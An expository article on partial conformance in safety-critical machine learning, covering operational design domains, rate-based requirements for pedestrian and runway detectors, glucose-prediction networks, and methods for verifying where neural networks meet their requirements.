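# Partial conformance and restricted operating domains in safety-critical machine learning

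## Requirements, input spaces and learned components

In safety engineering, partial conformance means that a component meets a requirement for a stated part of its originally intended inputs, and its developers claim nothing for the rest. The idea matters most for machine learning, where developers fit a model to examples instead of writing out rules. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images may meet its requirement by day but miss too many pedestrians on rainy nights. Its developers can keep improving it, or they can claim conformance for daytime only and design the car not to rely on the network after dark. Most worked cases come from aviation and automated driving, and some come from medical devices.

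### From a hazard to a requirement

A safety requirement is a stated condition that the behaviour of a system or component must satisfy, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. Engineers derive these requirements from possible harms. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the process under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety when systems malfunction. Engineers first list the hazards, meaning events or vehicle states that could lead to a crash, such as following another car too closely. They then write top-level safety goals to address these hazards, and refine the goals into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements on particular pieces of hardware and software. An assessor should be able to trace any software requirement back to a hazard.

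Research on landing aircraft by camera also derives requirements from the whole system down to the learned component. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a future in which a single pilot may not manage every task of a landing alone. At the level of the whole system, the aircraft must be able to land whenever it is inside an approach cone, a set of positions and orientations in front of the runway. The machine-learning constituent (the aviation term for one or more models with their data processing, treated as a single unit for assurance) must estimate where the aircraft is relative to the runway. A network first draws a box around the runway in the image, a further stage finds the runway's four corners, and a calculation without machine learning turns the corners into a position. The resulting requirement on the first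 network is only that its box contain the complete runway, with a margin of *x* pixels on each side.

Cappi and colleagues do not derive how large *x* should be, or how often the box may be wrong, for the landing to stay safe. They leave that aside as non-trivial work. Automated driving has the same gap. Its safety cases are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observed that these safety cases set requirements for the car, while proposals for perception software set them for the network, and that no argument connected the two. They offered a template for such an argument. Without one, a network can meet its requirement and still leave the vehicle unsafe.

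A requirement can also vary with conditions. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, give an example in which a network must recognise 90% of pedestrians on fine days and 85% on rainy nights. The numbers are only illustrative, but stating a requirement this way is useful because it ties each level of performance to the conditions in which it applies.

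### Programs and learned components

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) distinguishes programmed components, which are implemented in a programming language, from machine-learning components, which are trained models. A programmer writes code to fit an existing specification, and a tester compares the two. To train a model to recognize runways, however, developers supply inputs paired with the correct outputs instead of writing down what a runway looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the examples.

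Some requirements for learned components cannot be specified completely. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". Engineers can specify the obstacle requirement precisely and program it with radar, lidar and signal processing. The pedestrian requirement depends on a human category whose conditions of membership no one can list in full. They advise programming whatever can be fully specified. Sometimes a stronger requirement makes this possible, since a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. This substitution fails if the car must hit one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) states that, for all but the most trivial applications, it is not feasible to specify the correct output for every input.

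What remains is a partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a pair of conditions, *pre* on the input and *post* on the input together with the output. A component *F* satisfies it if, for every input *I*,

*I* satisfies *pre* ⇒ (*I*, *F*(*I*)) satisfies *post*.

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one allows one or more. A partial specification for pedestrians can include a necessary condition, that the object is less than 8 feet tall, and a sufficient one, that it stands upright and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. A person in a wheelchair meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the specification allows either answer and the network has to learn which to give from examples. A partial specification can also be an invariance, such as the requirement that an image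 classified as a pedestrian keep that classification when shifted one pixel to the right.

Such rules are valuable because each covers an unlimited number of inputs, while a training set covers only the examples it contains. They are also harder to apply than they look. The rule about legs and arms defines something hard to specify in terms of other things that are just as hard to specify, and a computer given only pixels cannot check it directly.

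The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the component's specification, though one that will always be incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki don't accept training data as a substitute for a specification, because nothing guarantees that the examples represent future inputs, and a network that reproduces its examples has not passed any independent check. The disagreement is partly over the word "specification". Almost anyone can say whether a given picture contains a pedestrian, so people can check the behaviour case by case, but they cannot define it in general terms, and safety standards rely heavily on general statements. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that only about half remained usable without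 a specification, even on the generous assumption that people could understand the model's inner workings.

### Input space and data

The input space of a component is the set of all inputs it could receive. For a camera network, that means every possible image. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the second version of a public collection of runway pictures, uses images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possible images has about 7.6 million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise. Pictures of runways are a tiny fraction of them, and no one can list them all or define them with a simple rule.

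Developers therefore work from samples, which they usually divide into three sets, as Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) describe in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*. The model learns from the training set, developers tune its settings with the validation set, and they hold back the test set to assess the finished model. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, validated it on 1,458 images of 5 others, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 more. They divided the data by runway because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked information from training into validation.

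The data distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. In the sample by Kuwajima and colleagues, 40% of the images come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. A network's overall error rate depends on this mixture. For example, a network that fails on 50% of rainy-night images and 5% of all others would have an overall error rate of 9.5%. In a city where rainy nights supply 30% of the images, the same network's error rate would be 18.5%.

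Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this kind of change covariate shift, in which the probability *p*(*x*) of meeting an input *x* changes, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label *y* given that input, stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets does not protect against this shift. The split makes the two sets alike, as Kuwajima and colleagues point out, but does not show how either relates to the data the system will meet in operation.

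### Limits of use, old and new

Engineers limited the use of their products long before machine learning. An aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which pilots may fly it, and a sensor's data sheet gives the temperature range in which its readings are reliable. A sensor's failure outside that range is not considered a defect. Cappi and colleagues give a similar range as an example for their landing system, which might have to work from −5 °C to 40 °C.

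The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions, such as weather, place, speed or altitude, for which engineers design a system or component. The engineering society SAE introduced the idea for automated driving in its standard J3016, and the European aviation regulator EASA later adapted it to machine-learning constituents.

The limit on a learned component, however, has a different origin. The designer of a temperature sensor knows that temperature matters and why, and if the sensor works at 20 °C and at 40 °C, physics gives good reason to trust it at 30 °C. Test pilots explore the edge of a flight envelope partly by trial, but they know which quantities to vary. Trusting a network in the same way means assuming that an input between training examples should receive an output between theirs, as the National Academies explain. Some learning algorithms have difficulty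 satisfying this assumption.

A learned component may depend on a condition that nobody thought to list. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model, as Salay and colleagues noted in their analysis of ISO 26262, so the limits may change. Developers can therefore specify the conditions they want in advance, but they have to find out after training how much of that domain a particular network can handle.

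Developers sometimes restrict the operational design domain (ODD) because they anticipate a problem. Cappi and colleagues judged that an object detector without further support would hardly be able to pick the right one of two parallel runways, so they restricted the ODD to approaches where only one runway's cone contains the aircraft. They add that such a restriction must go back to the system level for negotiation. It is a serious limitation for an airline because, according to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. *LARD 2.0* extends the domain to these airports.

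### Outside the domain, unlike the data, or wrong

When a runway detector meant for clear daylight is used in thick fog, the conditions lie outside its ODD, the image is unlike its training data, and the box it draws will probably be wrong. These problems occur together so often that people use their names interchangeably, but each depends on something different. Whether the conditions are outside the ODD depends on the ODD's written definition. Whether the image resembles the training data depends on which images the developers collected. Whether the box is wrong depends on the runway's true position and the particular network.

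Dario and colleagues' ODD for their detector requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° of its centreline, and banked by no more than 10°, among other limits. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight. They found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the original LARD collection, about 64%, met the geometric part of this definition.

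They discarded the other 4,344 pictures before training. Had they kept them, the network would have learned from thousands of pictures taken outside its ODD. On an approach from one of those positions, it would have received a familiar image and quite possibly produced a correct box. The only problem would have been that nobody had claimed it would work there. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same aircraft position near the edge of the cone can fall inside it in one source of imagery and outside it in another, because the sources place the runway slightly differently.

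An aircraft can be well inside the cone on a clear day and still have a camera that overexposes. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of every training image, and treated an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if any of these fell in the extreme tails, for instance the outermost 1%. An overexposed image fails that test even though it is within the ODD, and the runway may still be clear enough for the network to draw a correct box around it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give an idea of how common such successes are, using small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, and 37.9% at a factor of 4. They find no objective point at which the pictures stop being like the training data, and argue that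 only the training images themselves are unambiguously inside the distribution.

The case most dangerous for safety looks like nothing special. The aircraft is in the cone, the day is clear, the image is as bright as most of those in the training set, and the box is in the wrong place. Guérin and colleagues call this an in-distribution error. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is right,

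*D_f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. Replace *f* with another network and this set will probably change, while the ODD and the dataset stay exactly as they were.

Judging whether a predicted box around a runway is right also requires a threshold. Dario and colleagues divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area the two cover, and require a score of at least 0.7. Most applications use a threshold of 0.5, so they would accept a box that scores 0.6, which Dario and colleagues count as an error. A requirement that sets a maximum error rate also allows some errors, so a network can meet it over a whole range of conditions and still be wrong about individual images within that range.

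Terminology varies across the literature. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly enough to cover all of these problems, but they distinguish the causes using the example of a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe lies outside the ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images points to a gap in the data. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. These distinctions matter in practice because more images may fix a gap in the data but do nothing for a car in the wrong country. "Out-of-model-scope" also has a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for an image whose internal representation in the network lacks the features the network normally relies on, regardless of whether the answer is right.

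During a flight, position sensors can show whether the aircraft is in the cone, and a simple calculation can show whether the image is unusually bright. But checking whether the box is right requires the true outline of the runway in the image, and a system that had that outline would not need the detector.

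## Failing a requirement and meeting it within limits

A car cannot check its detector's answers against the truth while it is driving, so anyone who relies on the detector relies on a general claim that its developers made beforehand. In its simplest form the claim is

for every input *x* in *D*, requirement *R* holds,

where the domain *D* is some part of the input space. People tend to remember *R* and forget *D*. If the detector breaks *R* somewhere in *D*, it is non-conforming for *D*. If all of those failures lie outside a smaller domain *D′*, the same detector, without any retraining, conforms for *D′*. Nobody can say whether a network conforms until someone has named the domain.

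*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* states the claim as a contract, with assumptions and guarantees in place of Salay and Czarnecki's conditions on input and output. The assumptions cover the surrounding system as well as the operating conditions, so they could include a clean lens or a camera mounted at a certain height. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that products can't be tested for conformance to a standard unless someone has specified the criteria for conformance. For a learned component, those criteria include the domain.

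### A detector by day and by night

Suppose a pedestrian detector must miss no more than 1% of pedestrians. Its developers test it on 10,000 pedestrians, 8,000 by day and 2,000 by night.

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Limit of 1% | Limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | meets | meets |
| Night | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | fails | fails |
| All hours | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | fails | meets |

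The detector fails a 1% limit over all hours combined. On these counts, ignoring sampling error, it meets the limit in daylight. The developers may therefore be able to claim conformance for daylight, but not for all hours.

Now suppose the limit were 3%. The overall miss rate of 2% would pass, and a developer who looked only at that figure would release a detector that misses one pedestrian in every twelve or thirteen at night, which is far above the limit.

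This can happen because the requirement is a rate. If *R* applied to each input separately, as in "never miss a pedestrian within 10 metres", then a claim that was true for *D* would be true for every part of *D* as well. A rate is an average over the domain, and a good average can cover a bad part. It also shifts with the mixture of inputs, as it did for the network that failed on rainy nights, and *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* accordingly assigns a probability to every input in the ODD. If a share *w* of the pedestrians appear at night, the detector's overall miss rate is

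0.5% × (1 − *w*) + 8% × *w* = 0.5% + 7.5% × *w*.

In the test, *w* is 0.2. The detector stays within the 3% limit until a third of the pedestrians appear at night. It could have passed a 1% limit if the testers had included only 500 pedestrians at night. They could then have expected about 40 misses at night, for a total of 80 misses in 8,500 pedestrians, or 0.94%.

A claim about a rate should therefore either state the mixture of conditions or set a separate limit for each condition, such as at most 3% by day and at most 3% by night. Separate limits expose the night failure however many night images the test contains. But they only help with divisions that somebody thought to make. The night rate is itself an average over lit streets and unlit country roads, and the day rate includes tunnels and low sun. Developers could keep dividing the conditions for a long time, but each part would contain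 fewer test pedestrians.

### What "partial" refers to

"Partial conformance" does not appear to be an established term in safety or machine learning standards. The definition here is a working one, and readers may have seen the term used differently.

One field, web accessibility, does define something close to partial conformance. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are rules for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. BOIA's *WCAG and Accessibility* explains that a site's owner may publish a "statement of partial conformance" for a page that does not conform but could if certain parts were removed, usually third-party material the owner cannot control. *What Partial WCAG Conformance Means* describes conformance as binary, so a page that misses one applicable criterion does not conform. The owner cannot make the page conform by declaring the faulty part out of scope.

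The detector's developers want to do almost exactly that by excluding night-time use and claiming conformance for the remaining conditions. Treating the two cases differently is easier to defend than it looks, because an exclusion is useful only if the system can act on it. A car can be designed not to use its detector after dark, but a blind visitor who needs the faulty part of a page gains nothing from a statement that excludes it.

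A supplier can also conform partially by meeting only some requirements. Some software standards allow a claim of conformance with a list of exceptions, and NIST describes how a standard may be divided into profiles, each a subset of the whole, because many applications do not need every feature. In both cases the supplier reduces *R*, whereas the daytime claim keeps all of *R* and restricts *D*.

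"Partial correctness" is a different idea, from the logic of programs that Tony Hoare set out in 1969. A program is partially correct if, whenever it starts in a state that satisfies its precondition and finishes, the result satisfies its postcondition. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. A program that always runs forever is therefore partially correct for any postcondition. An ordinary feedforward network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of operations, so partial and total correctness are the same for it. The detector's failure at night is a wrong output rather than a failure to finish.

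In program logic, narrowing the domain from *D* to *D′* amounts to strengthening the precondition, for example from "an image from the car's camera" to "an image from the car's camera in daylight". In Bertrand Meyer's design by contract, the caller of a routine must satisfy the precondition, and in return the routine must deliver the postcondition. If a square-root routine accepts only non-negative numbers and a caller passes it −4, the caller is at fault.

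The comparison has limits. A caller can test whether a number is negative with a single instruction, while a car has to judge from its sensors whether there is enough daylight. The programmer knows exactly why −4 is excluded, whereas the detector's developers excluded the night because of some test counts. And a broken precondition in a program usually hurts somebody who agreed to the contract or could have read it, but a pedestrian crossing the road at night never saw the detector's.

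### From a failed claim to a valid limited one

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey of methods, reports that industrial safety standards suggest limiting the domain in which critical machine-learning functions operate, because the technology is not yet ready for unrestricted use. But a written restriction can easily fail to protect anyone. Even if the evidence shows that the detector meets its requirement by day, a claim limited to daytime use has to meet four conditions: the developers have to state the operating region before use, the system has to be able to recognise that region in operation, something safe has to happen outside it, and the restricted system has to remain useful for its purpose.

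If the developers promise only that the detector works "in good light", they can say the light was not good when it misses a pedestrian at dusk, and again after every other miss, so no accident could count against their claim. They avoid this by setting the boundary before anyone uses the detector. They can set it after testing, since in the example testing revealed the difference between day and night. But if they choose conditions because the detector did well in them, those results will tend to overstate its performance, so they should check it in those conditions on fresh data.

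A region can be stated in advance and still be useless if nobody can tell whether a new input belongs to it. "The detector works on every image that it gets right" is true, but checking whether a new image qualifies requires already knowing the answer, as with the runway detector's box. A more tempting mistake would be to exclude pedestrians in dark coats if the detector often missed them. The car would have to detect the pedestrian to determine that the exclusion applied.

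Daylight is a much better boundary, because the car can calculate the sun's height from the time and its own position, and confirm daylight with a light sensor. Even this boundary is imprecise, since a road tunnel can be dark at noon. Mattioli and colleagues point out that the environment of a learned component is often too complex to reduce to a clear input domain. Developers can deal with some of this by drawing the operating boundary well inside the region where the detector worked, for example by requiring the sun to be several degrees above the horizon and the light sensor to detect daylight. The car then rejects some images that the detector could have handled, but accepts fewer that it can't. The set of inputs the car accepts needs to lie inside *D′*, which is harder to achieve than naming *D′* correctly.

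If the car recognises that night has fallen but keeps using the detector, the daytime claim remains true because it applies only by day, but the car still misses 8% of the pedestrians it meets. The limited claim about the detector therefore needs a second claim about the whole car, that in every situation in *D* but outside *D′* it does something else that is safe. It might refuse to begin a journey that would end after sunset, return control to an attentive driver, or use another sensor with its own evidence of performance at night. None of these is automatically safe, and some responses, such as stopping in the fast lane at sunset, replace one hazard with another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes a template for arguing the safety of a system that contains at least one machine-learning element and a safety monitor. The template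 treats the arrangement around the learned part as needing its own argument.

The last condition is that the system must still be useful within its limits. A pedestrian detector approved only for roads without pedestrians would satisfy the other three conditions if the car could recognise such roads and stay on them, but it would have no use. Approval for daylight only may be enough for a delivery van that works from nine to five in summer, but not for a night bus.

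A guarantee can be true but useless, and this is a safety problem if the function exists to protect people, though it seems to be only a commercial one if the function just adds convenience. If engineers added automatic braking because the car would otherwise hit pedestrians after dark, switching the braking off after dark brings the original hazard back. The engineers of the whole system need to decide on the daytime limit, as with the single-runway restriction on the landing system. The detector's developers cannot settle it alone because the hazard belongs to the vehicle.

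### Concessions and regrades

The quality-management standard ISO 9000 names the options a manufacturer has when a product fails its requirements. It calls any failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. The other definitions below use the wording of the 2015 edition, which the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces in its online glossary. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has replaced that edition.

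ERA's *Concession* entry defines a concession as permission to use or release a product that does not conform. A concession usually covers a specific use and a limited quantity or period. For example, one might allow twenty test cars to use the pedestrian detector at night for three months, with a trained driver ready to brake. The detector would still be non-conforming, and everyone involved would know it. ERA's *Deviation permit* entry defines a deviation permit as permission given before the product is made.

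ERA's *Regrade* entry describes regrading as altering the grade of a nonconforming product so that it conforms to requirements different from the initial ones. For example, a mill might sell steel that is too weak for one grade as a lower grade, and the steel would then conform. Regrade is the ISO 9000 term closest to partial conformance, because the product meets a requirement instead of being excused from it.

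Limiting the detector to daylight and raising the permitted miss rate from 1% to 3% for all hours both replace the original requirement with one the detector meets. Users can see where the detector is weak from the daylight limit, but not from the higher miss rate. Anyone who reports that a learned component conforms "to revised requirements" should therefore say whether the revision changed the operating domain or the required performance.

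ISO 9000 also separates a nonconformity from a defect, which is a nonconformity related to an intended or specified use. ERA's *Defect* entry notes that the distinction matters in law, particularly for product liability, and that information from the provider, such as operating instructions, can affect the intended use. A clear instruction not to use the detector at night might therefore change whether a miss at night counts as a defect. The instruction might not be enough, though, because the final draft of the new edition of ISO 9000 defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. People customarily drive at night, so a buyer could reasonably expect a safety feature in an ordinary car to work then, even if the manual says not to use it.

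### Qualified or not, or valid for a domain

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given at a meeting of the US aviation regulator, describes a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. According to the presentation, a deployed model is software, and it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which record known problems that the developers have not resolved by the time of approval.

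On the other view, a model is valid over some region of inputs, and the task is to find that region. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) call this region the "domain of validity" in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*. They studied networks for an artificial pancreas, a set of devices that measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin automatically. Each network uses the last 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses to predict the glucose level an hour ahead.

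The requirement comes from physiology. All else being equal, more insulin must not raise the predicted glucose. A network that breaks this rule could lead the pump to give insulin to somebody whose glucose is already low, which risks coma or death, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered. Networks can easily learn that insulin raises glucose, because people take large doses just before meals that raise their glucose, and the network's data often include the dose and the rise but not the meal.

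Kushner and colleagues compared three networks of about the same accuracy, with between 61% and 63% of each network's predictions within 20% of the true value. To check the requirement, they gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. They used an optimisation program to bound how much the larger dose could raise the prediction, over all glucose histories that stayed between 40 and 400 mg/dL and did not change implausibly fast.

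Two of the three networks failed. The extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the predicted glucose by roughly 25 mg/dL. Some of the histories the program found were unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the check with 10,800 glucose histories from a clinical trial and got nearly identical results. In one of these cases, the latest reading was 43 mg/dL, far below the 70 mg/dL threshold for low blood glucose. Increasing a dose given 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

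Kushner and colleagues found these failures well within the range of the training data. This matters because researchers can use the convex hull of that data, the region that a sheet stretched tightly around all the training points would enclose, as a rough estimate of the domain of validity. The hull shows where the developers had examples on every side, but it doesn't directly show whether the network obeys the requirement there. The detector's daytime region has a better basis, since its developers measured the miss rate itself.

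The two failing networks also failed in every smaller domain the researchers tried, so none of these domains is a valid *D′* for them. The violations became markedly smaller when the researchers considered only high glucose levels, from 180 to 300 mg/dL, and slower changes, but they did not disappear. They were larger in the normal and low ranges. The researchers suggest that this follows from the data. Nearly half of the readings were high and only 6% were low, and people with high glucose often take a correcting dose without eating, so the data from that range show insulin followed by a fall in glucose.

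The third network met the requirement over the whole domain. Its designers had constrained its weights during training so that a larger insulin input could never raise the prediction, and its typical error was 46 mg/dL, the same as the first network's. Narrowing the domain is therefore not always the best response to a failure. If developers can state a requirement precisely enough to build it into the model, as they could here, they may be able to keep the domain they wanted. They probably could not do this for a requirement such as "detect all pedestrians".

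The two views of the verdict are compatible once the claim is complete. When *D* and *R* are fixed, the claim is either true or false, and a near miss makes it false. If *D* is left open, we can ask for which domains the claim is true. On the counts above, the pedestrian detector fails for all hours but passes for daylight, and these are separate claims. The aviation presenters likewise describe safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at thresholds and of accepting some errors, so by "correct" they must mean that the model meets its thresholds for its approved use.

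There is still some disagreement about how much the size of a violation matters. Kushner and colleagues measure both whether a network breaks the requirement and how badly. A developer needs to know how badly when deciding where to look for a usable domain, but an assessor deciding whether to approve a network for high glucose levels does not, because even a small violation there breaks the requirement. A similar difficulty arises with open problem reports. A daytime claim could still be valid despite a report that the detector often misses people in one tunnel, if the miss rate across the day stayed within the limit and the car could handle the tunnel safely. But a report that the detector misses 8% of pedestrians at night could not support a claimed miss rate of 1% for all hours, and the developers would have to change the detector or the claim.

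## Proving where a neural network meets its requirement

Kushner and colleagues chose each smaller glucose range by hand, then checked whether the networks obeyed the insulin rule there. Developers can also start from the network and compute the set of inputs on which it meets the requirement. For an input space *X*, a network *f* and a requirement *R*, this set is the conforming region,

*C* = {*x* in *X* : *R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds}.

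Here *R* must apply to each input separately, as "the output is at least 0" does, rather than be a rate. When *R* concerns only the output, *C* is the set of inputs in *X* that the network maps to acceptable outputs, called the preimage of those outputs within *X*. The scope that Guérin and colleagues define for a model is the conforming region for the requirement that every answer be true.

### Why a yes-or-no answer is easier

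Most verification tools for neural networks either prove that *R* holds for all of *X* or return a counterexample, a single input that breaks *R*. The counterexample gives no information about the other inputs. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that two networks can both fail this check even though one fails on far more inputs, so a developer cannot use the check to choose the safer one.

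Even the yes-or-no problem is NP-complete, so the known algorithms can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Computing *C* exactly is harder still. Most of the networks in this research are built from neurons that apply the function relu(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is "on") and turns a negative one into 0 (the neuron is "off"). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and its conforming inputs are easy to describe. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns can never occur, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, still consider exact computation intractable at scale because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Marzari and colleagues prove that even counting the failing inputs is #P-complete,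 which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas the yes-or-no problem is only as hard as finding one solution.

Researchers therefore approximate *C* from inside or outside. An under-approximation *U* contains only inputs that the algorithm has proved good. An over-approximation *O* contains every good input and possibly some bad ones, so that

*U* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *O*.

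A safety claim needs *U*, because *O* may include inputs on which the network fails. The network fails everywhere outside *O*, so developers can use *O* to decide where to stop looking for inputs that meet the requirement. If the algorithm approximates the failing inputs instead, the roles switch, and an over-approximation supports a safety claim because the network meets its requirement on every input outside it.

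### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input and two neurons,

*f*(*x*) = relu(*x*) − 2 relu(*x* − 1), for *x* in [0, 3],

and require *f*(*x*) ≥ 0. Up to *x* = 1 the second neuron is off and *f*(*x*) = *x*. After that *f*(*x*) = 2 − *x*, which falls below 0 when *x* passes 2. The conforming region is [0, 2].

An algorithm can approach this answer with interval bounds, which need no knowledge of the function's shape. If *x* lies between *a* and *b*, with *a* at least 0, then relu(*x*) lies between *a* and *b*, and relu(*x* − 1) lies between relu(*a* − 1) and relu(*b* − 1). The output must therefore lie between

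*a* − 2 relu(*b* − 1) and *b* − 2 relu(*a* − 1).

If the lower bound is at least 0, every input in the interval is safe. If the upper bound is below 0, every input is unsafe. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the interval in half and repeats the test on each half.

| Round | Interval | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 3] | −4 | 3 | undecided |
| 1 | [0, 1.5] | −1 | 1.5 | undecided |
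| 1 | [1.5, 3] | −2.5 | 2 | undecided |
| 2 | [0, 0.75] | 0 | 0.75 | safe |
| 2 | [0.75, 1.5] | −0.25 | 1.5 | undecided |
| 2 | [1.5, 2.25] | −1 | 1.25 | undecided |
| 2 | [2.25, 3] | −1.75 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 3 | [0.75, 1.125] | 0.5 | 1.125 | safe |
| 3 | [1.125, 1.5] | 0.125 | 1.25 | safe |
| 3 | [1.5, 1.875] | −0.25 | 0.875 | undecided |
| 3 | [1.875, 2.25] | −0.625 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 3 | [2.25, 2.625] | −1 | 0.125 | undecided |
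| 3 | [2.625, 3] | −1.375 | −0.25 | unsafe |

After three rounds, the algorithm has proved [0, 1.5] safe and [2.625, 3] unsafe. Developers could claim conformance on [0, 1.5], which is three quarters of the true safe region. The over-approximation contains everything not yet proved unsafe. It runs from 0 to 2.625 and includes inputs such as 2.5, where the output is −0.5.

Only one of the three undecided intervals, [1.875, 2.25], contains both good and bad inputs. On [1.5, 1.875] the output never falls below 0.125, but the interval bound is −0.25. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of relu(*x*), at *x* = 1.5, with the largest value of relu(*x* − 1), at *x* = 1.875, and no single *x* gives both. Shorter intervals reduce this error. Every further round leaves three undecided intervals half as wide as before, so their total width shrinks from 1.125 to 0.5625 and then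 to about 0.28. It never reaches zero, because some interval always contains the boundary at 2.

### Regions suggested by the data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses what developers already know about their inputs by starting from labelled examples instead of halving. It assumes that a network should behave consistently where many nearby examples share a label. It groups the examples with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre, starting with as many clusters as there are labels. It splits any cluster that contains more than one label in the same way, until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster then defines a candidate region, with a centre and a radius.

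A verification tool called Reluplex checks each candidate region. It either proves that the network gives the same label to every point in the region, including those between the examples, or returns a counterexample. The checks cover small areas and can run in parallel. When a region fails, a weaker result that Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness may still be useful. For example, a traffic-light classifier might confuse green with yellow somewhere in a region but provably never confuse green with red.

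*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reports results for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural-network version uses 45 networks, each with six hidden layers and a total of 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the two speeds. The network advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Using 2,662,704 labelled inputs, the researchers found 177 regions where they could prove properties of the network's advice. They proved that the advice was always right in 125 regions and that the network avoided particular wrong advice in the other 52.

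One of the 125 regions contains every input whose five scaled values differ from (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) by a total of at most 0.28. The network always advises that no turn is needed there. If each input's full range has length 1, this region fills less than 0.05% of the input space, so even many such regions may leave much of the space without a proof.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the regions as assumptions in a proof about a whole system. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They divide the proof into two contracts. One covers the brakes and vehicle, and guarantees that the car stops in time if the network reports red. The other covers the network, and guarantees that every image in a proved region gets the label of the region's centre. Engineers can check each contract with a tool suited to that component, without modelling the car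 and its camera images together.

The two contracts imply the stopping requirement only for red-light images inside a proved region. The network could report green for any other image without breaking its contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as conditional, and propose run-time guards that detect inputs outside the regions and trigger a fail-safe action. The traffic-light case illustrates the method, and they do not report a completed proof for a car.

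### Counting failures and listing safe boxes

Marzari and colleagues count exactly how many inputs break a requirement by running a yes-or-no verifier twice on each part of the input space. One run searches for an input that breaks the requirement, and the other for an input that meets it. If only one run finds an input, the whole part either breaks or meets the requirement. If both do, the algorithm halves the part and repeats the checks. On a small network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, the algorithm found that 8,951 of 10,201 possible inputs broke the requirement, a violation rate of 87.7%.

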